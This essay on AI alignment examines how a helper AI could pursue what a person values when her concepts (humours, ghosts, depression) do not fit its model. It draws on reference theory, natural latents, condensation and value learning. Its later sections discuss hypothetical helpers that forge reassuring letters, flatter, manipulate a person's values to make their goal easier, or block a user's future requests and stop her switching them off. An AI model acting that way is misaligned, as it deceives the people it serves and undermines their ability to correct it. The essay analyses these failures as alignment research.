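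Many readers disliked Demski's argument because people's actual beliefs are often terrible. More evidence can repair some bad priors. If Mara gives modern medicine odds of one to a thousand against the humoral theory, and each trial result is ten times as likely if modern medicine is right, three results bring her to even odds, and six bring her to a thousand to one in favour of modern medicine. A helper with a hospital's records would reach that conclusion almost at once. But if she gives modern medicine no probability at all, no amount of evidence will help, and a helper with her prior would keep bleeding her brother. Demski therefore wants the helper to use the prior that people would endorse on reflection. That seems right, but much of the difficulty remains in specifying what counts as reflection.

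The helper also has to find out what Mara's utility function is. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) separates two things that a person's feedback mixes together. One is the person's ontology, which the paper defines as a map from what actually happens to the features the person cares about. The other is what the person believes about those features after seeing part of what happened. In an experiment the paper cites, people rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. A system that knew what these people believed could have inferred that they were approving of grasping.

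In Lang and Forré's model, the value of an event is a weighted sum of its features, and a person's feedback applies the same weights to the features the person believes are present. Suppose Mara's possible features are "he is well" and "the letter is cheerful", with unknown weights a and b. If the helper asks her only about honest letters, she believes that both features are present or that neither is, so a score of 1 for a cheerful letter shows only that a + b = 1. If the helper then tells her about a cheerful letter forged while he was ill, and she scores it 0, b must be 0 and a must be 1. Lang and Forré prove that such ambiguity disappears if the beliefs prompted by the observations span, in the linear algebra sense, all the combinations of features that can occur. Their theorem requires the helper to know Mara's beliefs, or at least to have a model that could be translated into her beliefs.

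### When no map fits the world

The true world may not fit the fixed model under any map. For example, a drug might cure infection with probability 0.99, when the fixed model allows any help to work with probability at most 0.9. Every hypothesis in Mara's prior would then be false. Evidence would still move her towards whichever hypothesis predicted best, which might be a strange one. She might conclude that her brother had some complicated illness which produced the same letters without ever breaking the rule. She would resemble Arbital's diamond maximiser, which could accept quantum physics only as a simulation inside a world of classical atoms.

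Concepts like "ghost" can fail in another way. Suppose that in an agent's fixed model there is always a ghost in the attic, either content or miserable, and the model puts no limits on what anybody would observe in either case. Every theory of the world then fits the model, because one can add a ghost that affects nothing. The agent never stops believing in the ghost and can never learn whether it is content or miserable. If the fixed model also had a "no ghost" state with its own reward, the agent could learn that the attic was empty and know the reward for that state.

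The fixed model, which Kosoy calls immutable, therefore has to contain an answer for every way its concepts could fail, because the agent can't repair it later. A person who discovers that something she valued never existed may decide to value something new. In Kosoy's framework, that decision would count as a change in her preferences, not something she learned.

### Work since then

Kosoy and her collaborators have since concentrated on hypotheses that only partly specify the environment. After *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) came a paper by Kosoy and Pathak (2026), *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. In each round of their problem, the learner chooses an option, and an adversary then picks a probability distribution over outcomes from a set that the true hypothesis allows for that option. The learner has to find out which hypothesis is true,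 and its regret over T rounds is

T × V − (expected total reward)

Here V is the highest reward per round that an agent who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. If the best option could yield anything between 0.4 and 0.8 on average, V is 0.4, and the learner doesn't have to match the 0.8 that an adversary might have allowed.

Kosoy and Pathak give a learner for a class of such problems, with linear rewards and constraints, whose total regret grows roughly as the square root of T. It runs in time polynomial in T and the size of the problem. Several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so computer scientists believe no efficient method exists for them. The result is progress towards agents that could use underspecified models in practice, which the 2019 bound did not address.

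But the learner sees the outcome of every round and knows how to calculate its reward from it. It could learn to get cheerful letters, but the theorem does not apply to a brother whose condition the learner never sees. Kosoy and Pathak contrast their problem with partial monitoring, an older field where the signal need not reveal the reward, but which measures regret against the best action for the true environment. Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* lists her group's main topics as learning from reusable parts, agents that reason about their own thinking, and interactions between several agents. Hidden rewards are not on the list, though the work on agents that reason about their own thinking is meant to cover traps, which any regret bound must handle if it allows for the agent's death.

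## What a person's concepts refer to in the world

Suppose two medical theories predict the same letters and disagree only about whether a carrier without symptoms is well. Then one of them can be right only because of what Mara's word "well" refers to. Philosophers have two main accounts of reference. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained it by a word's causal history, and David Lewis explained it by how well a thing fits the role people give the word. All three wrote mainly about language, but their accounts apply to desires too, since someone who wants water presumably wants whatever "water" refers to.

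### Water before chemistry

On an older view, a word refers to whatever fits the description a speaker associates with it. Nothing fits the description in Mara's old books, so on this view there is nothing she has been hoping for. Kripke argued against the view in his 1970 lectures, *Naming and Necessity*. Many people know only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagined a case in which a man named Schmidt found the proof and Gödel stole it. He judged that people who say "Gödel" would still be talking about Gödel, even though the description fits Schmidt. On Kripke's account, the name refers to Gödel because his parents gave it to him as a baby, others picked it up from them, and each new speaker meant to use it for the same person.

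Putnam extended this to kinds of stuff in 1975. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is another compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. The two liquids look and taste alike, and both quench thirst. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew what these liquids were made of, so Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth had the same thoughts and sensations when they said "water". Putnam held that Oscar's word still referred to H₂O and his double's to XYZ. Each used the word for any liquid of the same kind as the samples around him, and a liquid's kind depends on its chemical composition, even if nobody can yet find out what that composition is.

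So when Oscar wanted water in 1750, he wanted H₂O. His brain and his double's are alike in every relevant way, but their utility functions have different inputs. An observer who examined only the brains could not tell which inputs belonged to which man's utility function.

Reference determines which proposition "I have water" expresses, but not whether Oscar wants that proposition to be true for its own sake. Suppose a trader brings him a barrel of XYZ without telling him what it is. On Putnam's account, Oscar has not received water. If he only wanted to quench his thirst, he still got what he wanted, because water was just a means to that. If he had promised his mother water from the spring where she was born, the trader has cheated him.

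This account looks promising for Mara's case. She learned the word "well" from people who were up and about, long before she opened a medical book. The word therefore refers to the condition those people shared, and the theory of humours is her mistaken belief about it. But those people shared many conditions, such as being free of plague, cheerful, able to work and alive. Pointing at a sample doesn't show which of its kinds a person means, a difficulty Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny called the qua problem. Samples of water have one chemical structure that explains most of their behaviour, but healthy people may have nothing so simple in common.

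Tracing a causal history back to its start can also give the wrong referent. Gareth Evans pointed out in 1973 that "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland, which Marco Polo misapplied to the island. A sailor who wants to reach Madagascar today wants to reach the island, regardless of what the name first referred to.

### The best fit to a role

Lewis began with the role. In one of his examples, a detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to commit a murder, and adds many details about what each of them did. The listeners have never heard of X, but they understand the name at once, because X is whoever did the things the story attributes to X. Scientific terms work in the same way. One writes down everything the theory claims about the term t, replaces t with a blank, and looks for the thing that makes the result true:

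t = the x such that T(x)

Theories are usually wrong about something, so Lewis allowed a term to refer to a thing that fits the role imperfectly, provided the fit is good enough and nothing else fits about as well. He gave no numbers, but we can use invented ones to apply this to Mara. Suppose she has four beliefs about being well, some more central than others.

| Mara's belief about being well | Weight | True of a normally working body? | True of good spirits? |
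|---|---|---|---|
| It lets people get up and work | 4 | Yes | No |
| Fevers and wounds end it | 3 | Yes | No |
| It feels good | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| It consists of balanced humours | 2 | No | No |
| Total weight of true beliefs | 10 | 8 | 1 |

If a fit of at least 60 percent is good enough, "well" refers to a normally working body. If the belief about humours had a weight of 12 instead, a working body would score only 8 out of 20 and the word would refer to nothing. So what Mara has been hoping for depends on which of her beliefs she would most readily give up.

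The two accounts can differ on what would make Mara's brother well. Suppose everyone in the village where she learned the word carried a worm that left them slightly tired. On a simple causal account, "well" refers to the condition the villagers shared, worm included, so a drug that killed her brother's worm would make him less well. On Lewis's account, a body without the worm fits the role better, although Mara has never met anyone without it. Almost anyone would want the drug for their brother, which favours Lewis's account. Putnam could reply that the villagers were impure samples of health, as muddy water is an impure sample of H₂O. That seems right, but we can't call a sample impure without already having some idea of the role.

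Hans's ghost is a harder case for a simple causal account. If he first used "the ghost" for whatever was scratching in his attic, and that was a squirrel, then his ghost is a squirrel and he gets his wish when it falls asleep. A causal theorist would reply that Hans got the word from stories, and that its history ends with whoever made them up. On Lewis's account, the word refers to nothing, because a squirrel is a very poor fit for the role of a dead person who haunts a house.

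The case of the woman who tries to keep her ancestors' ghosts happy is less clear. The wishes her ancestors expressed while alive fit part of the role, because her ancestors really had those wishes and her lies go against them. But wishes can't notice a lie or suffer from it. She has no exact threshold for deciding whether the fit is good enough, and anyone who tries to rescue a utility function after a discovery faces the same uncertainty.

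For the word "depression", the samples are patients. If their symptoms reinforce one another and no hidden condition causes them, a causal theorist might conclude that the word refers to the whole self-sustaining pattern. Or the word might be like "jade", which turned out to cover two different minerals. The pattern is also a good candidate on Lewis's account, because it persists, it explains why the symptoms occur together, and treatment can end it. It lacks only the property of being something beyond the symptoms. Lewis came to think that if several patterns fit such a word equally well, it is ambiguous between them, which leaves the choice to the patient.

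Both accounts rest on judgements about cases, and people's judgements differ. In 2004 Edouard Machery and colleagues gave the Gödel story to undergraduates in New Jersey and Hong Kong. The Americans tended to agree with Kripke, while the Hong Kong students tended to say that the name refers to Schmidt, the man who fits the description. If people follow different rules for what a name refers to, a helper needs to know which one Mara follows.

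Putnam exposed another gap in Lewis's account. Fit is too easy to achieve if any property can be a candidate. "In good health until next Christmas and ill afterwards" fits all of Mara's samples, and with enough ingenuity one can find referents that make nearly any consistent set of beliefs true. Lewis replied in the early 1980s that some properties are more natural than others, and that words refer to natural ones when possible. He looked mainly to physics to identify them, which helps more with "electron" than with "well".

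### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) offer a different standard in *Natural Latents*. They ask when a person can be sure that one of her concepts has a counterpart in someone else's model, even if she doesn't know what that model contains.

Suppose Mara and a doctor both observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. These could be reports of her brother from spring and from autumn. Each of them has a model with latent variables that explain the reports. A latent variable L is natural if it meets two conditions:

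- **Mediation:** once L is known, neither part carries any further information about the other, so P(X₁ and X₂, given L) = P(X₁, given L) × P(X₂, given L).
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out L, so L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container comes close to meeting both conditions. A thermometer gives nearly the same reading in any corner, and given the temperature, the positions of molecules in one corner reveal almost nothing about those in another. A weaker version of redundancy, for systems with many parts, requires only that L can still be worked out after leaving out any single part. The bias of a die satisfies this over 1,000 rolls because any 999 of them give nearly the same estimate, although a single roll reveals very little.

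The main theorem assumes that Mara and the doctor divide their observations into the same two parts, give the same probability to every combination of observations, and each have a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Mara can then be certain that her latent M is a function of the doctor's latent D, whatever D is, if and only if M also satisfies redundancy.

The proof starts by fixing the value of D, which makes X₁ and X₂ independent. Since M satisfies redundancy, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. So M has a single value for each value of D. In the other direction, the doctor could use all of X₁ as the latent, because someone who knows X₁ learns nothing more about it from X₂. M must then be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, of X₂.

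If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, and the two people have the same concept under different names. Different minds might also arrive at natural latents independently. Any variable that fully explains the connection between the two parts must contain at least the information in the natural latent, so a mind with limited memory has reason to store only that information.

### Two runs of a coin

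In practice, the conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Let m be the information that X₁ and X₂ still carry about each other once D is known, and let r be the largest uncertainty about M that remains after seeing just one of the parts. Then

uncertainty about M, given D ≤ m + 2r

In their example, a woman tosses a coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. She initially thinks every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Let D be the coin's bias and M the majority side in the first run. The tosses are independent given D, so m is 0. The first run determines M completely, but someone who saw only the second run would have an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about M. D therefore determines M to within about 0.12 bits.

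A rough calculation confirms the 0.058. After 1,000 tosses, the bias is known to within about 0.03. The majority side is uncertain only if the bias is within that distance of one half, which has a probability of about 0.06, and in that case the uncertainty is about one bit.

The majority side isn't a natural latent. Even if we know it is heads, the bias could be 0.6 or 0.9, so the first run would still help to predict the second. The exact bias fails the other condition because it can't be fully recovered from one run. According to *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), someone who has seen one long run learns about half a bit more about the bias from a second run of the same length, however long the runs are. This is because doubling the number of tosses halves the variance of the estimate. A coarser concept is easier to recover from each run but explains less of what the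 runs have in common.

For two measurements that follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the same essay works out the full trade-off between the two kinds of error. A latent that explains all of the correlation leaves at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits that can't be recovered from one measurement alone, which is 0.46 bits when ρ is 0.9. If the two errors are kept equal, the smallest each can be is 0.18 bits.

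Exact natural latents are therefore very rare. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) gives an example with two copies of a random bit. If the copies are perfect, the bit is a natural latent. If there is a 1 percent chance that random noise replaces one of the copies, they still carry 0.955 bits of information about each other, but no non-constant function of one is certain to match a function of the other. The lack of an exact latent matters little for a coin's bias, because the missing half-bit concerns the last digits of the bias, and hardly any decision depends on those.

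The assumption that the two people make the same predictions is more serious. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives the example of a channel for sending a million-bit message. Alice is almost sure that it works, Bob is almost sure that it produces random noise, and each gives the other's theory a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. Alice's natural latent is the whole message, while Bob's is empty. About 50 bits of evidence, the amount in 50 coin tosses, would move either of them to the other's view, yet their concepts differ by a million bits. Several readers thought the concepts should differ this much, because a small experiment can overturn a theory along with its concepts. That is a fair defence of natural latents, but it also means that Mara can't assume her concepts match the doctor's just because a short conversation would bring them to agree.

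### What the theorem translates

By the theorem, Mara's claims about humours can translate into the doctor's terms even though nobody has humours. Suppose she can judge the balance of her brother's humours from his appetite alone or from his colour alone, and that infection and anaemia, in the doctor's model, explain everything that appetite and colour have in common. "His humours are in balance" must then be a function of the doctor's variables, such as "he has neither infection nor anaemia". Mara's concept doesn't have to satisfy mediation, because the short proof uses only redundancy on her side and mediation on the doctor's.

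The same reasoning applies to Hans. If he can tell that the ghost is restless from the noises either before or after midnight, and his neighbour explains both by the wind, then "the ghost is restless" translates as "the wind is strong". This may suit Hans, who only wants a quiet night. But suppose the woman who honours her ancestors judges their mood by the harvest, and would reach the same judgement from either of her two fields. "My ancestors are happy" then translates as "it has rained enough", and a helper who relied on the translation would offer her irrigation. The translation preserves everything she could infer about the fields from her concept, but not why she cared about her ancestors. De Blanc's method for translating goals had the same defect.

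Depression may not meet the theorem's conditions. If poor sleep directly worsens mood, the two remain linked among patients with the same overall severity, so severity doesn't satisfy mediation. A single symptom also isn't enough to determine severity. In that case, the theorem doesn't rule out the mismatch that Demski feared.

The theorem also assumes that the two people agree about what they observe, but a helper will change what there is to observe. For example, a translation that relied on the brother's letters may stop working once someone hires a forger to write them. One reader of the essay on tiny mixtures suggested also comparing models' predictions about interventions, which would be closer to what a helper needs.

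### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but people organise what they know with many concepts, some more general than others. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) covers whole systems of concepts. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory with an information desk whose clerks look up answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to keep the total amount of text as small as possible.

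*Elementary condensation* (2026) works through a small example. A coin flip sets the topic to animals or tools, and each of three words is then picked at random from two on that topic ("cat" or "dog" for animals, "hammer" or "saw" for tools). Storing each word separately takes two bits per word, so answering a question about the first two words means reading four bits, although those words contain only three bits of information because they share a topic. A better system stores the topic once, under a tag for all three words, and adds one bit for each word. Answering the same question then means reading three bits, the fewest possible. If the system files the topic under only the second and third words, the first word needs its own copy of the topic, and the question again requires reading four bits.

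Eisenstat proved that if two systems both achieve the minimum for every set of questions, their concepts correspond. Any concept in one system, together with the more general concepts above it, determines its counterpart in the other and is determined by it. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case, in which one concept applies to everything and each observation has some private detail of its own. Condensation fits medicine better because "well" could apply to all the reports about Mara's brother, and "infection" only to those that mention a fever.

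Demski points out that some data have no perfect or even nearly perfect condensation, and that the results depend on an artificial rule for fetching notebooks. Two people's concepts may also correspond only in small groups. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) gives the example of a path that goes up or down at random at each step. Two people summarise the path by recording its height at different moments. None of one person's records matches any single record of the other's, but a few of the other's records are enough to estimate each one fairly well. Mara's "well" might likewise correspond to several of the doctor's variables rather than to any single one.

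Demski also suggests treating the given variables as the questions a person wants to answer. The agreement theorem then applies to people who already want to answer the same questions, and which questions those are depends partly on what they value.

### Do separate minds form the same concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a good deal of convergence must already happen, because babies learn new words from a handful of examples. A child who hears "dog" a few times could not guess what it means without already having a short list of likely meanings.

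Experiments on AI systems partly support the same conclusion. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared models trained on images with models trained on text. For each captioned picture, they checked whether the items most similar to it in one model were also the most similar in the other. Better language models agreed more with the image models, but the best overlap was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues found a much closer match between pairs of text models. These models represent each text as a long list of numbers, and the researchers' program learned to convert one model's lists into another's without ever seeing the same text in both. In the best cases, the converted lists had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the real ones, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction.

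In the same year, Changde Du and colleagues compared language models with people. They showed the models three objects at a time, from a set of 1,854, and asked which was the odd one out. From about 4.7 million answers, they derived 66 dimensions that explained the models' choices. Many were easy to interpret, such as whether something is an animal or food. The dimensions resembled those earlier researchers had derived from human answers. They also matched patterns of activity in parts of the human brain that respond to faces, bodies and places.

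These results may show only that the models learned from similar material. Their photographs, text and code were all produced by people, at a human scale and for human purposes. A mind that learned from radio signals or the chemistry of soil might divide up the world quite differently. Learning from shared human material is good enough for a helper that has to understand Mara, but the results are weaker evidence that the world itself would lead any competent mind to these concepts.

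*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that one training method recovers the hidden variables of a broad class of simulated worlds, up to a linear transformation. Within that class, the guarantee holds only if the hidden variables follow a normal distribution. A linear transformation can also mix the variables. If they were a man's health and his mood, the model might represent their sum and their difference, and a helper would still have to work out which combination Mara cares about.

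Condensation has had little testing. *Elementary condensation* scores several ways of extracting concepts from small language models. One of them, a sparse autoencoder, describes a model's activity with many features, only a few of which are active at once. On artificial data with known concepts, it got 86 percent of the way to the best possible score. On a task where the shared concept was a choice among 50 words, an older statistical method, principal component analysis, scored better because the autoencoder used up its features on single words. The score therefore seems to measure something real about how a method organises information. But the experiments didn't check whether two systems that score well contain the same concepts, which is the claim that matters for translating what people want.

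### Valuing what is not natural

Most examples in this research are things like gases, coins, dogs and trees. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes the research for rarely covering friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness, although much of the debate is about human values. The essay proposes test cases ranging from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness, but does not yet work through any of them.

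Its readers suggested some difficult additions. One doubted that "chair" is a natural concept, because rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. Another suggested honesty. A person who sets an ant trap makes the ants think they are carrying food home, but hardly anyone would call this dishonest. In war, an ambush deceives the enemy, yet most people judge it less harshly than waving a white flag to lure soldiers into a trap. A third reader's explanation was that "dishonest" includes a judgement that the behaviour is bad. Two people could then agree on every fact about an ambush and still disagree about whether it was dishonest.

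This is a strong objection to using naturalness as a test of what people can want. Mara's desire for honest letters is real even if no natural latent corresponds to honesty, and she would gain nothing by replacing it with a desire about a similar but more natural concept. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees translation when its conditions hold, but translation may still be possible when they fail, because the doctor's model may happen to contain the right variable.

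A defender of natural latents can answer part of the objection by choosing different observations. Chairs have little in common physically, but their height and the way people behave around them are both evidence of what chairs are for. Honesty may similarly be a natural latent over what people say, if their verdict on one case predicts their verdict on the next, and learning whatever links those verdicts would be useful to a system trained on human language. This works only as far as people apply the word consistently. It also gives the helper a concept of what people call honest, whereas people who argue about whether an ambush is dishonest usually think that some people are applying the word wrongly.

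Particular individuals raise a separate problem. Mara wants her brother to be well. A latent that one could recover from either spring or autumn reports of him might include his voice, build and memories, but his double on Twin Earth has all of these too. If her brother fell ill while the double stayed healthy, Mara would not have got what she wanted. Kripke's account explains why, since years of use connect her brother's name to one particular baby. Lewis's account gives the same answer if the role includes her brother's history, such as growing up in the same house as Mara.

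## Defining the target by pointing at the person

Mara can refer to her brother by name without being able to describe him completely. Perhaps a helper's goal could refer to what she wants in the same way. The helper's designers would write "whatever Mara wants" and leave the helper to find out whether that concerns letters, bodies or humours.

In his follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*, Demski calls such a goal a compressed pointer. A full description of what Mara wants would be enormous, and nobody has one, but the goal "cooperate with Mara" is short. A helper could adopt that goal while knowing almost nothing about her, and would then have a reason to learn more.

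### Value learners

According to LessWrong's *Value Learning*, Daniel Dewey suggested an agent of this kind in 2011. A value learner considers many candidate utility functions and weights each by how likely it is to be the right one. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives a version in which the expected utility of an act a is

Σ P(w, given e and a) × [Σ P(u is hers, given w) × u(w)]

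The outer sum runs over possible worlds w, the inner sum runs over candidate utility functions u, and e is the evidence so far.

Suppose the helper thinks Mara's utility function is equally likely to range over her letters or over her brother's condition. Sending help is worth 0.9 on either function. Forging letters is worth 1.0 if the function ranges over letters and 0.6 if it ranges over her brother's condition, an average of 0.8, so the helper sends help. If it can ask her first, it will forge letters if she wants letters and send help if she wants her brother well, which raises the average to 0.95.

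Asking is worthwhile only because the formula scores each world by the function that is probably hers in that world. A helper that scored every world by its present half-and-half weights would value forging at 0.8 even after Mara had said she wanted letters. Asking would then be worth 0.85, and the helper wouldn't ask. Armstrong warns that designers can easily make this mistake without noticing. *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that is uncertain whether to deliver a sandwich to a customer's home or office. If it judges by its present values, it has no reason to find out.

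Someone also has to specify what counts as evidence that a utility function is Mara's. The usual plan is to divide a model of her into what she wants, what she believes and how she goes wrong. Demski cites Armstrong's result that behaviour doesn't determine this division, even for an observer who prefers simple explanations. A Mara who wants her brother to be well and plans sensibly acts just like a Mara who wants him to be ill and gets every plan backwards, and the second description is hardly longer than the first. People often read each other's wishes correctly, so they must start with assumptions that rule out the second description, and the helper would need those assumptions too.

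### The domain comes back

The helper could average a function over letters with a function over the brother's condition only because a world contains both the letters and his condition. So before any learning starts, the designers have to choose a domain large enough for every candidate function.

Dewey chose the agent's own history of actions and observations. *What is ambitious value learning?* also lets the helper's utility depend on its history, and adopts that model by assumption. But if every candidate ranges over histories, their weighted average does too:

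V(h) = Σ P(u is hers, given h) × u(h)

*Value learners & wireheading* points out that this is another utility function over histories. Like any other, it can't distinguish a world where Mara's brother recovers after the helper shuts down from one where he doesn't.

Armstrong's version ranges over worlds, which solves that problem but brings back the difficulties of physical states, because the worlds have to be described in some ontology. If no world on the helper's list contains humours, no candidate utility function takes the balance of humours as its input. As the helper learns, it can shift weight between functions of disease and functions of mood, but it can never arrive at the function Mara would have written down herself.

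Armstrong's formula can leave this unresolved, because the probability that a function is Mara's need not be 0 or 1, even given a complete description of the world. A helper that knew every fact about Mara and her brother could still split its weight between "free of disease" and "able to work". But no further evidence would change the split, so the designers' rule would have fixed the compromise in advance.

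Pointing at Mara is still useful because it lets the helper investigate the choice between letters and her brother, so the designers don't have to guess. But they still have to choose the language for expressing the possible answers.

### A psychiatrist the patient would trust

Demski's own proposal leaves the person's values in her terms. The helper should pursue them using whichever models, by her standards, do well at tracking the things she cares about.

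Demski's test case is again depression, which the patient thinks of as a single hidden condition and the helper represents only as linked symptoms. He imagines a psychiatrist with a philosophy degree and a doctorate in psychology who has just won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. The patient may be unable to follow the theory, but she could still trust the psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed she is more than her own. She can have the concept of depression without thinking she is the best judge of when it applies.

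Her trust is a belief about how her depression and the psychiatrist's verdicts, both of which are in her own model, are related. She can hold that belief without knowing what, if anything, corresponds to depression in the psychiatrist's model. This avoids the type error Wentworth described, because nobody applies her utility function to facts from outside her model.

The psychiatrist's verdicts have to correlate with the truth and not with the patient's own estimate. Suppose that she thinks she is depressed in about half of all months, that she is right 70 percent of the time and the psychiatrist 90 percent, and that their mistakes are independent.

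| Adviser | Agrees with her | Right about her depression, by her own lights |
|---|---|---|
| The psychiatrist | 66% | 90% |
| A flatterer who repeats her opinion | 100% | 70% |

If the target were agreement with her estimate, the flatterer would do best. A helper with that target could also succeed by convincing her that she was cured. Demski still expects her opinion to move towards a good helper's, but only as a side effect.

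No outsider can measure the 90 percent, since it comes from her model and the condition may not exist outside it. Demski accepts this, and says it is up to people to decide what would count as a more accurate model of such a condition. The proposal is therefore only as good as the person's standards. After reading her old books, Mara might most trust the physician who knows the most about humours, and he would bleed her brother. Demski would presumably appeal to the standards she would endorse on reflection, as he does for her prior.

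He also mentions a weaker requirement, that the patient expects the treatments to do good, even if the patient is never convinced that the psychiatrist sees depression as it really is. A helper that needed only this kind of approval could do without the concept of depression.

### Matching models or following norms

Wentworth and Demski disagree about how much of this the person has to settle. In an exchange about Wentworth's essay, Demski argued that nobody should impose a solution from outside, because the right way to handle a mismatch between models depends on what the person being helped prefers. He doubted that any general method could find which parts of one model correspond to which parts of another, and thought people could manage without one.

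Wentworth thinks there probably is such a method, as long as it can report failure. For "ghost" it would report no match, which is much safer than returning a wrong one. If natural latents work as he hopes, such failures should be fairly rare. He concedes that there is no obviously correct response to a failure, and that an ideal solution would need the philosophical work Demski has in mind.

So they agree more than it first appears. Demski also wants the helper to recognise when no good translation exists. But a method that reports its own failures will detect only concepts that have no counterpart. For the woman who judges her ancestors' mood by the harvest, it would translate "my ancestors are happy" as "it has rained enough" and report no error, although she would reject that translation immediately. This supports Demski's side, because comparing predictions can't show why she cared about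 her ancestors.

One difficulty for Demski's approach is that a person's norms use concepts such as "trustworthy" and "better evidence", and the helper needs some match for these before it can consult the norms. It probably has to start by matching models and then let the person's norms overrule the result. One reader of the exchange combined the two steps by asking when the person would defer to the helper's model and which translation she would accept when she did. She would accept almost any competent match for trees, but she wouldn't accept the rain as a match for her ancestors.

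### Three treatments of an empty concept

When a concept refers to nothing, the helper can drop it, substitute the nearest real thing, or revise it in the way the person would endorse.

| Concept | Drop it | Substitute the nearest real thing | Revise it as the person would endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans's ghost | Hans loses nothing he wanted | Keep the squirrel quiet | Hans drops it |
| Mara's humours | No reason to send help | Get her brother's body working normally | Mara says what she had been hoping for |
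| The ancestors' ghosts | Honesty and hard work lose their justification | Carry out what the ancestors asked for in life | The woman needs time, and perhaps advice |

If the helper drops the concept, it never acts on a falsehood. This suits Hans, who would rather have no ghost, but it leaves out Mara's brother. Substitution suits Mara, but it depends on a measure of nearness, and if that measure is based only on predictions, the substitute can turn out to be the rain.

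Endorsed revision can give the same answer as dropping for Hans and as substitution for Mara, so it can be used to choose between them. That makes it the best of the three, but only if someone can say what endorsement is. Demski lists several attempts. One, coherent extrapolated volition, relies on what people would think if they were somewhat smarter, knew more and had grown up longer together. In another, debate, AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Debate looks promising if, as Stuart Armstrong has proposed, every terrible plan has a flaw that someone could describe and a person would recognise. Demski doubts this, because people might need to reflect for a very long time to find some of the features that matter, and there might be no manageable argument that establishes them.

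*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends the Jeffrey–Bolker framework to cover the refinement of a person's values. Refinement naturally describes what Mara does when she divides "well" into freedom from disease and the ability to work. Learning that nobody has humours is a different kind of change, because it removes a concept.

### Meeting the goal by changing the person

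All of these proposals share a weakness. If the goal is whatever Mara wants, a helper can meet it by changing what she wants. Demski calls this the hard problem of wireheading, as opposed to the easier problem of an agent tampering with its own reward.

Suppose the helper treats Mara's final opinion as decisive. It gets 1.0 if it persuades her to care only about letters and then forges them, and 0.9 if it helps her honestly. *Value learners & wireheading* suggests testing such designs by imagining a magic button that rewrites human brains and asking whether the system would expect to gain by pressing it.

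*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out when a learner can steer its own goal. Its example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The child would get a reward of 10 with a banker's goals and 1 with a doctor's, because banking makes reward easier to get. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact the child can't alter. But if the child knows the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask, so it asks the mother to get the higher reward.

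In 2015, Armstrong considered a rule forbidding any act that changes the expected probability of a goal, and found it too weak. The 2020 paper illustrates the problem with a coin toss that decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess. The agent is meant to want its own side to win, but before the toss it can arrange to swap the two goals. Each goal keeps its probability of one half, so the rule allows the swap. The agent will then want its own side to lose, which is much easier to achieve. Armstrong's stronger rule excludes the swap because it requires the probability to stay the same given any fact, including how the coin lands.

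The safest goal, then, depends on a fact the helper can't influence, such as what Mara wants at this moment. The helper could still influence what she will want next year.

### Serving the person as she is now

Demski therefore considers a helper that always serves the person as she is now, or as she was an instant ago, when the light now reaching the helper left her. Without time travel, the helper can't make its goal easier to achieve by changing her. The drawback is that its goal changes whenever she does.

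*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to order some. An assistant that serves the current Alice will place the order. If it foresees this on the first day, it has a reason to block the order, perhaps by closing her account with the restaurant. Demski replies that nobody can be fully aligned with a person who isn't aligned with herself. That is fair, but one reader added that a system much more capable than a human could do far more damage with the same inconsistency.

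The helper could instead serve the person as she was when it was switched on. This makes its goal stable, but it may then manipulate her later selves or stop them from switching it off.

Carroll and colleagues compare such choices using Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would become a believer if he saw one. Each showing scores −100 by his original standards and +100 by a believer's. Three showings therefore total −300 if the original Bob judges them all, +100 if Bob judges each one as he is at the time, and +300 if the final Bob judges them all. Only using the original Bob's standards protects him from being turned into a believer. But if he was already a believer when the system learned his preferences, using his original standards would lead the system to draw him back whenever he began to doubt.

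Serving the initial person can also make the later one miserable. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A helper that served only the initial Derek would push him to become a poet and to remain one.

If the helper serves Mara exactly as she was before she learned any modern medicine, it serves someone who thinks in humours. That is fine if her preferences at the time already implied what to do once she stopped believing in humours. If they didn't, a revision she endorses requires the judgement of a later Mara, which the protection against manipulation rules out.

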